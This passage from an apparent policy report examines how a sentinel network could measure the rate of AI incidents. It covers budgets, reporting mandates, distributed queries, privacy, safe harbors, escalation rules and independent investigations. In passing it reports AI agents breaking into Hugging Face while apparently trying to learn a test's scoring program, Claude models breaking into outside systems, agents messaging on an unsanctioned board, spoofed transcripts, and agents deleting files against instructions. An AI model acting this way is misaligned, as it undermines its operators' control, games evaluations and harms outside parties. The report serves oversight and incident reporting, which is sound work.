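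The sentinel column has no (AI) marks because most sentinel work on AI still consists of proposals and pilots. Its ratings could be too favorable.

Some ratings cover a wide range. Abraham and colleagues report an average delay of 170 days for driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database, but a median of one day for deepfakes after 2021. Delays matter more when harm spreads quickly. In CDC's example of Shigella, a contagious gut infection, health officials typically learned of a case 11 days after symptoms began. By then, the patient could have infected others, who could have infected more people.

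A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that reports arrive. *Hepatitis A surveillance* compared compulsory disease reports in Catalonia with laboratory reports from 2011 to 2015 and used the overlap to estimate the total number of cases. Compulsory reporting caught 49 percent of cases overall, but 77 percent of those in children under 15 and only 26 percent of those in older people. A duty to report AI incidents could produce a similar gap between large companies with compliance staff and small ones without.

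Compulsory reports can also be flawed. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) lists the problems with the crash reports that US regulators require for automated driving. Early details may be incomplete or unverified, some companies know more than others about their own crashes, and several reports may describe the same crash. The reports also omit how much the vehicles were driven, so they can't provide a crash rate.

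Sentinel networks get only a medium rating for stability because their funding can disappear. Staff cuts ended a CDC program that had extended NEISS, the hospital injury system, to injuries unrelated to consumer products. Douglas, a Reuters journalist, cites one source who expected data collection to fall by 20 to 65 percent. FoodNet, which tracks foodborne illness in ten US states, now requires reporting on fewer illnesses than before, according to *Relevance of social and structural determinants of health*. CDC warns that restarting a system can cost much more than keeping it running.

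Improving one attribute often worsens another. According to CDC, a more sensitive system may produce more false reports, and efforts to improve both sensitivity and accuracy can make a system so complex that fewer people are willing to take part. Such complexity is the main risk of the mixed system, which scores well in much of the table but would need several teams and a way to match their records.

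### Building a budget

Searching transcripts can be cheap. Suppose a site holds a million transcripts of 5,000 tokens each. Providers charge by the token, a small unit of text. The prices here are illustrative.

| Step | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First screen | 1 million transcripts × 5,000 tokens × $0.10 per million tokens | $500 |
| Second review of 2 percent | 20,000 transcripts × 5,000 tokens × $3 per million tokens | $300 |
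| Human review | 200 possible cases × half an hour × $80 an hour | $8,000 |
| Total | | $8,800 |

Human reviewers account for 91 percent of the total cost. Token prices would have to be ten times higher before the models cost as much as the reviewers. A team should replace the token prices in the table with its provider's current ones and add the charge for the models' answers, which the table leaves out.

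If the transcripts came from long agent runs and averaged 100,000 tokens, the two model stages would cost $16,000, twice as much as the human review. The reviewers would probably also need more than half an hour for each case.

Searching is only a small part of a network's cost. The next table extends the first example to 30 sites that together supply a million short transcripts a month. All the amounts are invented.

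| Item | Calculation | First year |
|---|---|---|
| Model screening and review | 12 × $800 | $9,600 |
| Human review of possible cases | 12 × $8,000 | $96,000 |
| Human checks of unflagged transcripts | 500 a month × 5 minutes × $80 an hour | $40,000 |
| Recruiting and connecting sites | 30 × $15,000 | $450,000 |
| Legal agreements and privacy reviews | 30 × $10,000 | $300,000 |
| Payments for the sites' staff time | 30 × $10,000 | $300,000 |
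| Core staff | 5 × $180,000 | $900,000 |
| Secure storage and outside audits | | $100,000 |
| Total | | about $2.2 million |

The models account for less than half a percent of this budget, so a team that budgets only for computing would run out of money before signing up its first few sites. In later years, without the one-off costs of recruitment and legal agreements, the total would fall to about $1.4 million, plus the cost of replacing sites that leave.

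Published costs for searching AI logs are scarce, so public health programs offer the best check on these figures. FoodNet covered about 48 million people and typically cost less than $7 million a year, according to *Foodborne Diseases Active Surveillance Network*, a review of its first two decades. That is up to about 15 cents per resident, or $700,000 for each of the ten states. The invented AI network would cost about $73,000 per site. A state is much bigger than a company, but the comparison suggests that the AI budget may be too low.

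The Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel System, which monitors the safety of medical products, is far larger. Despite its name, it analyzes insurance records from several organisations and isn't a network of sentinel sites in the sense used here. Those records covered 128.7 million actively enrolled people in April 2024, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). In 2019, Harvard Medical School reported that the contract to run the system could reach $220 million over five years. Spread evenly, the full amount would be $44 million a year, or about 34 cents per enrolled person.

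The contract covers only part of what the agency spends on the system. In FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with drug companies, officials were still discussing whether to disclose the full budget. They proposed using some of the money for ten government employees, who would run analyses in place of contractors. Even though the records are already electronic, the system needs skilled people to interpret them.

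The same minutes give an idea of what the money bought. Since 2016, Sentinel had completed 784 analyses, which contributed to 12 drug label changes and one product withdrawal, among other decisions. Its newer searches for unsuspected side effects have produced less so far. By the end of 2024, two of them had raised statistically significant alerts, and the agency closed both after deciding they didn't need further evaluation.

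A small system can be good value too. Kentucky's telephone calls to doctors cost about $480 for each extra case of hepatitis A they found. Staff then treated the patients' contacts and prevented an estimated seven more infections, at about $610 each. The cost per infection prevented is more useful for deciding whether to continue, but an AI team can calculate its equivalent only if it records what people did after each confirmed case.

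### Where the next dollar should go

Extra money can buy more transcripts, a better detector or a new site, and the best choice depends on what causes most of the uncertainty. In this invented example, a team wants to know how many incidents happen each quarter in three strata.

| Illustration | Consumer chat | Supervised business agents | Agents on firms' own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations or runs | 100 million | 20 million | 10 million |
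| Number searched | 2 million | 100,000 | 0 |
| Confirmed cases | 200 | 4 | Not known |
| Detector's sensitivity | 40% to 80% | 80% | Not known |
| Plausible number of incidents | 12,500 to 25,000 | 270 to 2,560 | 100 to 50,000 |
| Main cause of uncertainty | The detector | Too few transcripts | No site |

For consumer chat, 200 cases in 2 million conversations scale up to 10,000 across the stratum. Dividing by the highest and lowest plausible sensitivity gives a range of 12,500 to 25,000. For supervised agents, the range reflects chance, because a sample with only four cases could easily have had one or ten. The range for the last stratum is an expert guess of 10 to 5,000 incidents per million runs.

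Suppose the team has another $50,000 and that each option below costs about that much.

| Purchase | What it would achieve |
|---|---|
| 5.7 million more chat transcripts | Halves the chance error, from about 14% to 7%, but leaves the doubt about the detector |
| A test of the chat detector on 100 new known cases | If it catches 60, narrows the chat range to about 14,300 to 20,000 |
| 2 million more runs by supervised agents | If the rate holds, narrows that range to about 800 to 1,240 |
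| A first site that runs agents on its own machines | Provides the first real data on the stratum with the widest range |

The new site is the best use of the money if the team wants a total for all three strata. The top of the expert range, 5,000 per million, would mean 500 incidents in 100,000 runs. If the site found 30 cases in that many runs, using a detector that catches 80 percent of incidents, its rate would be about 375 per million. The top of the range would then look unlikely for this site, but other sites could have much higher rates, so the team should add a second and third site in the same stratum before searching more transcripts at the first.

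If the team only needs to know about consumer chat, the first step is to test the detector and, if it misses many cases, improve it. Raising its sensitivity from 40 to 80 percent would halve the average number of incidents before the first catch, as would doubling the number of transcripts searched. The two million extra chat transcripts would cost $17,600 a quarter at the earlier prices, so improving the detector is the better choice if it costs less than that.

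For supervised agents, money is best spent on more transcripts, because the detector works well and the team has found only four cases. This assumes the runs come from enough different sites.

A stratum with few incidents may deserve the money if those incidents could kill someone, so a team could multiply each range by a severity score before comparing them.

Existing systems have also paid to cover groups they were missing. Sentinel more than doubled its linked records of mothers and infants, to 11.8 million, by adding data from Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The replacement for NEISS will fill gaps in places such as Alaska and Hawaii, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2026).

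### The case for making everyone report

Universal mandatory reporting would require every provider and deployer to report every AI incident it knows about. Its appeal is that organisations couldn't choose to stay silent. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) compares two systems that covered New York hospitals. The state's compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events from 1998 to 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period.

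From 2016 to 2021, the US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance. In 2021 it made reporting compulsory for driver assistance and automated driving, and it then recorded 522 crashes in less than two years.

Both comparisons somewhat exaggerate the effect of the legal duty. The voluntary hospital system collected reports of events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, which may be a narrower category than New York's. The road figures compare investigations with reports, and more cars had the technology by the later period. Still, a 63-fold difference between the hospital systems is hard to explain by different definitions alone.

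Applying such a duty to all AI incidents might overwhelm the authority with reports. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, warn that broad rules produce many low-priority reports and make real threats harder to find. If one message in a million were harmful, as in the earlier illustration, ChatGPT alone would produce 3,000 incidents a day. Having people review each one for half an hour at $80 an hour would cost about $44 million a year. The US AI Safety Institute, the government body that then tested advanced models, had a budget of $10 million in 2024.

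Supporters can reply that software could sort the reports and that an authority could begin with severe events. Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting this way, with compulsory reports of narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports of lesser harm. This is sensible, but it gives up on universal reporting and would leave out small, repeated harms.

### CSET's hybrid proposal

Dixon and Frase wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They argue that no single kind of reporting is enough and propose three together:

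- **Mandatory:** organisations must report certain incidents, usually to a government agency.
- **Voluntary:** organisations and individuals may report incidents outside the legal rules, with clear guidance on how to do it.
- **Citizen:** members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups can report harm through an accessible public channel.

Dixon and Frase propose that one central body set minimum requirements and that agencies adapt them to their own fields. They base this on the experience of US hospitals. A nonprofit drew up a standard list of serious events, but some states adopted it in full, others changed it, and others wrote their own, so the resulting data are hard to combine. Voluntary reporting to a federal hospital safety program had a different problem, low participation. Only 103 providers had registered, while the country had 6,129 hospitals.

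The proposal also includes an independent agency to investigate major incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes. AI systems might carry the equivalent of a flight recorder to save technical details at the time of an incident. A shared classification and better logs would also help a sentinel team confirm and match cases.

But adding channels doesn't produce an incident rate. All three channels depend on somebody noticing the harm and linking it to AI, so they can miss the same incidents. Gailmard and colleagues, who also favor a hybrid, acknowledge that reports can't show the size of a risk without data on how much people use the system.

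Dixon and Frase could answer that the main purpose of reporting is to find causes and prevent repeats, which doesn't require a rate. They describe how New York used its reports to write new rules against operating on the wrong patient or body part. Such events fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. A drop that small could easily be chance, but one well-documented case can reveal a fault worth fixing. The proposal is strongest as a way to discover types of harm. It would be more useful for tracking trends if the minimum requirements included monthly usage figures.

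### The case for sampling

Officials and journalists want to know how common a harm is, and they will use incident counts if nothing better exists. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post from the AI Incident Database that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale. A random sample of deployments with a known amount of use would give officials and journalists an actual rate.

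Actively looking for cases can also make a large difference to the measured rate. *The impact of diarrhoea measurement methods for under 5s* combined studies from low- and middle-income countries and estimated that counting clinic visits gave a rate 97 percent lower than surveying households. No study had compared the two methods directly, so the exact figure is uncertain. Clinic counts are lower because most children with diarrhea never reach a clinic. Similarly, most people harmed by a chatbot probably never file a report.

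A sample will probably miss a single catastrophic event, and the operators of the most dangerous deployments may refuse to join.

A legal duty to report severe events can cover the first blind spot, which is the main argument for a mixed system. For the second, the team can publish several totals, each assuming a different incident rate among the sites that refuse to take part. Lawmakers could also make participation mandatory for the randomly selected sites only. This would burden far fewer organisations than universal reporting and still let the team estimate an incident rate.

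Compulsory participation would meet resistance if the team asked for too much data. Consumer Reports' *Product Injury Data Should Be Modernized* supports better injury data but objects to a reported push for at least 100 hospitals to give a private contractor patients' names, addresses and diagnoses. An AI team could avoid much of this conflict by leaving transcripts at the site and collecting only completed case forms and the total number of runs.

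## Securing access, handling alarms and acting on them

Deployers have one less reason to refuse access if transcripts stay at the site, but they will also want to know who runs the network and what the operator could do with damaging findings. The choice of operator therefore affects how much information a sentinel network can collect.

### Who could run the network

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides. It describes a reporting system in terms of seven design choices. The last column of the table lists suggested choices for a sentinel network.

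| Choice | Options | For a sentinel network |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or holding someone accountable | Learning |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, employees, companies, third parties, governments | Sites report to an operator that can't fine them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Whatever the case definition covers |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss or harm | Harm and near misses, in separate counts |
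| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for randomly selected sites if the law allows it |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, because the operator has to go back to the site with questions |
| Action after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing, disclosure and audits of the site's records |

Wei and Heim find that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. People won't voluntarily report their mistakes to an agency that may fine them.

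Of the bodies that could run the network, a regulator has the most power to compel cooperation, and the EU AI Office can already demand access to models. The main drawback is that a site that fears a penalty has a reason to read the case definition as narrowly as it can.

A safety institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, has technical staff but no power to fine anyone. It relies on agreements, so it couldn't make a reluctant deployer join. Its closest relationships are with model developers, so it would have to build new ones with hospitals, banks and software firms.

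A university or nonprofit has only the powers its contracts give it. Wei and Heim note that independent AI incident databases lack support from companies and governments, and that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. An independent database of US dam incidents has done better because federal programs, engineers and professional organisations supply it with records.

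Companies might trust an industry group with secrets they would keep from a government. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how members use the agreement. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) focuses on large-scale risks to public safety and infrastructure, so deployers would need another channel for reporting everyday harms. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the US government may also let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety standards. Such a body could make reporting a condition of membership, but it would depend on the companies it oversaw.

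The most promising arrangement divides these powers. A law would require the selected sites to take part, an institute or independent body would collect the data, and regulators would continue to receive reports of severe incidents under existing laws. This follows Wei and Heim's suggestion to use separate systems for different goals.

The operator should also open more than one reporting channel at each site. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of workers. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft striking wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent. At an AI site, engineers, frontline staff and users would each notice different failures.

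### Sending the question to the data

The Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel System overcomes a similar reluctance among insurers and health systems by leaving their records where they are. Each organisation converts a copy of its data into a common format. When the agency wants to know, for example, whether a drug increases the risk of stroke, Sentinel's operations center writes a program and sends it to the organisations. They run it behind their own firewalls, check the output and return summaries, which the center combines.

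An AI network could work the same way. Suppose the operator wants to know whether a new version of a coding agent deletes more files against instructions:

1. The operator writes a query that specifies the dates, the model versions, the case definition and the version of the detector.
2. It tests the query on made-up transcripts, then at one site.
3. Each site's security and privacy staff inspect the query before running it on their own computers.
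4. The query counts the runs in which a forbidden deletion was possible and flags suspicious ones.
5. The site's reviewers read the flagged transcripts and complete a case form for each.
6. The site returns its counts, along with the share of planted test cases that the detector caught.

With invented numbers, the answers might look like this:

| Illustration | Old version: cases / runs | Per million | New version: cases / runs | Per million |
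|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 8 / 400,000 | 20 | 12 / 200,000 | 60 |
| Site B | 6 / 300,000 | 20 | 9 / 150,000 | 60 |
| Site C | 6 / 300,000 | 20 | 3 / 150,000 | 20 |
| All sites | 20 / 1,000,000 | 20 | 24 / 500,000 | 48 |

The overall rate more than doubled, but the rate at Site C did not change. If Sites A and B had both connected the agent to the same file-cleaning tool, a second query could collect every site's rate with and without that tool.

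Health agencies often withhold counts below 11 to protect patients. Applied to this network, that rule would hide every individual site's case count in the table except the 12. Grouped summaries like those from Anthropic Insights have the same limitation. The network could publish only totals and let two or three named analysts see the small counts under a confidentiality agreement.

The common format would also take work, since deployers log agent runs in many different ways. Because sites run the queries themselves, a dishonest site could leave out its worst transcripts. The check against computing bills described earlier would expose missing runs, and the operator can occasionally send someone to repeat a query on site.

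### Privacy and trade secrets

Keeping data at the site doesn't exempt it from privacy law. In the EU, searching a transcript counts as processing personal data, so the site needs a legal basis for the search, and a further one if the transcript reveals information about someone's health. A user's consent may not be enough, because people also tell chatbots about their relatives, patients and colleagues.

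The operator's legal status can also affect its access to data. US health privacy law lets a hospital share patient information without the patient's permission if the recipient is a public health authority legally authorized to collect it, or a contractor working for that authority. A private research group that is neither would usually need another way to get the data, such as obtaining patients' permission or having identifying details removed.

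Trade secrets are harder to handle because outsiders can't easily tell what a company has a good reason to hide. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the information could help other developers move faster. As a partial remedy, METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

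A sentinel agreement should include the same right. It should also list figures that a site can never withhold, such as the number of runs searched and the number of confirmed cases. Otherwise, a site could redact its results whenever they looked bad.

### Protecting sites that report candidly

A useful incident report explains what failed and what engineers knew beforehand. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that the same details could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor build a case against the company.

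US aviation has dealt with this conflict since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send accounts of their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The FAA can't use these reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. A pilot who files within ten days can also avoid the penalty for an accidental violation if the FAA has not found another violation in the previous five years, but the violation can stay on the pilot's record.

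One objection is that protection can shield negligence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told AI companies "we cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). The objection is stronger for companies than for pilots, because a careless pilot may die in the crash, while a company may save money by skipping a safeguard and leave others to suffer the harm.

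The aviation rules suggest protecting the report but not the conduct it describes. A regulator could not use a site's report against the site but could still act on evidence from elsewhere, and victims could still sue. Sites would lose protection if they acted deliberately, reported late or failed to fix the fault. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal from the policy think tank IAPS, would combine liability protection with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Without such penalties, a company could gain immunity by filing a report too vague to learn from.

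### The US federal process

The US government has moved from threats to protection in about two months. In early October 2026, President Trump named four officials to lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no statutory authority. In its first case, which came from Anthropic, a model that should have filled in a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. The task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and that it would not tolerate "delayed notification".

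*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the task force adopted its charter on October 15. That started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that participants in the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

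A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. As Hoefer describes it, a "control incident" occurs when an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The definition excludes actions that an attacker directs, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. The guidance also covers near misses and creates channels for reporting both.

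A sentinel network could use this definition for one of its counts, but not for its main one. Many control incidents cause no harm, and an agent that deletes a customer's files on an attacker's instructions still causes an AI incident as this report defines it.

On November 12, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The task force also urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes this as encouraging regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

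The latest step is a planned presidential memo. 정 (2026), in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, relays a Bloomberg report of December 7 that the memo will require agencies to review their policies so they can limit liability for people and companies who voluntarily report security flaws or incidents. The memo covers incidents that no current law requires anyone to disclose, and agencies will have 12 months to act. Companies remain responsible for repairing the damage and preventing a repeat. The memo would extend protections in a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, which is due to expire on December 11 unless Congress renews it.

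So far, the process has focused on cybersecurity and the largest developers. It would not supply usage figures, and it would do little for a hospital whose note-taking assistant invented a diagnosis.

### From an alarm to a warning

When a site's numbers cross an alarm threshold, the team should verify the problem, preserve the records, search other sites, notify those at risk, investigate and publish.

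To verify an alarm, someone should first check whether the site changed its detector, lost part of its denominator or entered the same case twice. A second reviewer then applies the case definition to the transcripts without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

The site should stop deleting logs as soon as the alarm sounds, even before anyone has verified it, because unneeded copies are easy to discard later. It should save the complete log of each affected run and ask the provider to keep the exact model version available. Investigators should compare the saved transcripts with records the agent could not edit, such as network logs, because the transcripts may be false. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined in that case were spoofed.

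Investigators can search for the same fault elsewhere using the distributed queries described above, starting with sites that have the same model version, then those with the same tools or instructions. Matias and Zhang note that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, other developers found similar incidents of their own that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

Notification shouldn't wait for a full explanation. If the people affected can still limit the damage, they should be told first, followed by the provider and any sites with the same setup. Legal reporting deadlines run separately. The team should record when the event happened, when somebody detected it and when the victim heard about it. Anthropic's false homicide tip reached Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected the problem in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. Most of that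 delay came before detection, so a stricter notification deadline would have done little to shorten it.

### Testing the rules for escalation

Some alarms need a response from more than one country. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested a set of rules for recognising them. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
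2. Does it fall under an existing legal exclusion, such as one for military use?
3. Did it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, stolen model weights or a developer's loss of control? If so, it escalates even without proven harm.
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that the assessor should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe?
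6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Did it cause permanent damage with effects in other countries?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems share?

The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage; mass sexual deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence; multi-agent data poisoning |
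| Alert: share information or offer support | A database exposed on an agent platform; misaligned behavior by an autonomous agent |
| Discard: no international response | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military AI targeting; a failure to pass on a credible warning |

The rules worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. They worked less well for the deepfakes and the psychological harm. Neither scored above Level 3 in any category on the written severity scale, and escalation on severity requires Level 4. The assessors escalated both only because they grouped many small harms together, but the scale has no way to add up harm across categories. An assessor who followed it literally could have misclassified both.

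The three discarded cases are also worth re-examining. The rules excluded the military case because they defer to existing legal exclusions, however serious the harm. Help with a chemical weapon should trigger immediate escalation, so discarding the ricin case implies that the evidence of help was too weak. A sentinel team should mark a case like that as unresolved and reopen it if the evidence improves. The unheeded warning may not have needed an international response, but a network should still count it, because people could ignore the network's own alarms too.

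The rules are also weak on psychological harm, which occurs continuously and in many countries. It always meets the criteria for spread, so the rules would raise an alarm every day or never. Gomez and colleagues propose following the example of banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an unusual change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. A sentinel network would provide the rates needed to apply such a rule.

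### Investigating and publishing

A company that investigates itself knows its systems best but also has the most to lose from the findings. METR's work on the Hugging Face breach shows how much a short outside investigation can add. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on events from July 7 to 13. They say that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those they mark.

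METR did the work without payment, according to noze. It found that about 1,200 agents meant to stay isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that 700 had taken part in the attack. The agents were apparently trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

Six days is too short to find out why the models behaved this way. According to The Decoder, METR says thorough investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. Retraining a model without part of its data would help even more. A deployer couldn't offer that, so an investigation at a sentinel site would need the provider's cooperation.

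METR's agreement with Anthropic, which covers the four break-ins by Claude models, is broader. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. Both investigations depended on the company's consent, so a company with more to hide could decline.

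Anthropic's account shows why early publications should separate facts from explanations. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that its targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic had rerun the models from different points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. It concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. The early disclosure was still useful because the facts about which systems the models had entered didn't depend on the explanation. A sentinel team could publish such facts within days and label any explanation as provisional.

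### What GovAI would require

GovAI's September 2026 brief would turn much of this into legal duties for frontier developers. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible.
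5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early, candid reports by piloting safe harbors.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The third would remove the company's veto over outside investigators. The fourth and fifth would help a sentinel team the most, because it can't confirm a case if the logs are gone or nobody knows whose agent acted. But the brief is aimed at developers, and deployers hold much of the evidence of harm, so a network would still need its own agreements on what hospitals, banks and software firms must keep.

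The last recommendation is easy to neglect. A team could follow it by keeping each case open until the site has made the fix and a new query shows that the rate has fallen.

### Signs that a network is decaying

A network can keep publishing quarterly figures long after they have stopped being informative. The most visible sign is sites leaving, especially risky ones. Suppose 20 sites have 10 incidents per million runs, another 10 have 40, and all have the same number of runs. The average is 20. If five of the riskier sites leave, it falls to 16 even though no agent has become safer. The team should recalculate each trend using only the sites present throughout, and publish how many sites left and their last known rates.

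A report of zero cases is harder to interpret, because the site may not be looking. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach about its models' break-ins had not noticed them. The network should accept a report of zero cases only if it includes the number of runs searched and the share of planted cases caught. If nothing has changed, a site that averages four cases a quarter has only about a 2 percent chance of finding none in a given quarter, so the network should visit a site that suddenly reports none.

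Definitions can drift without anyone deciding to change them. Reviewers tired of false alarms may dismiss more cases than they used to. Sites may also adopt mismatched categories from their providers. Gomez and colleagues point out that OpenAI measures risk factors for psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", which only partly overlaps with these.

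To detect drift in their judgments, reviewers at every site can classify the same 50 old transcripts each quarter, with the earlier decisions hidden. If they confirmed 20 cases last year and confirm only 14 of them now, a 30 percent fall in the network's incident rate could come entirely from the change in how they classify cases. The team should rotate the reviewers who do this check, because reviewers who repeat it will start to remember the answers.
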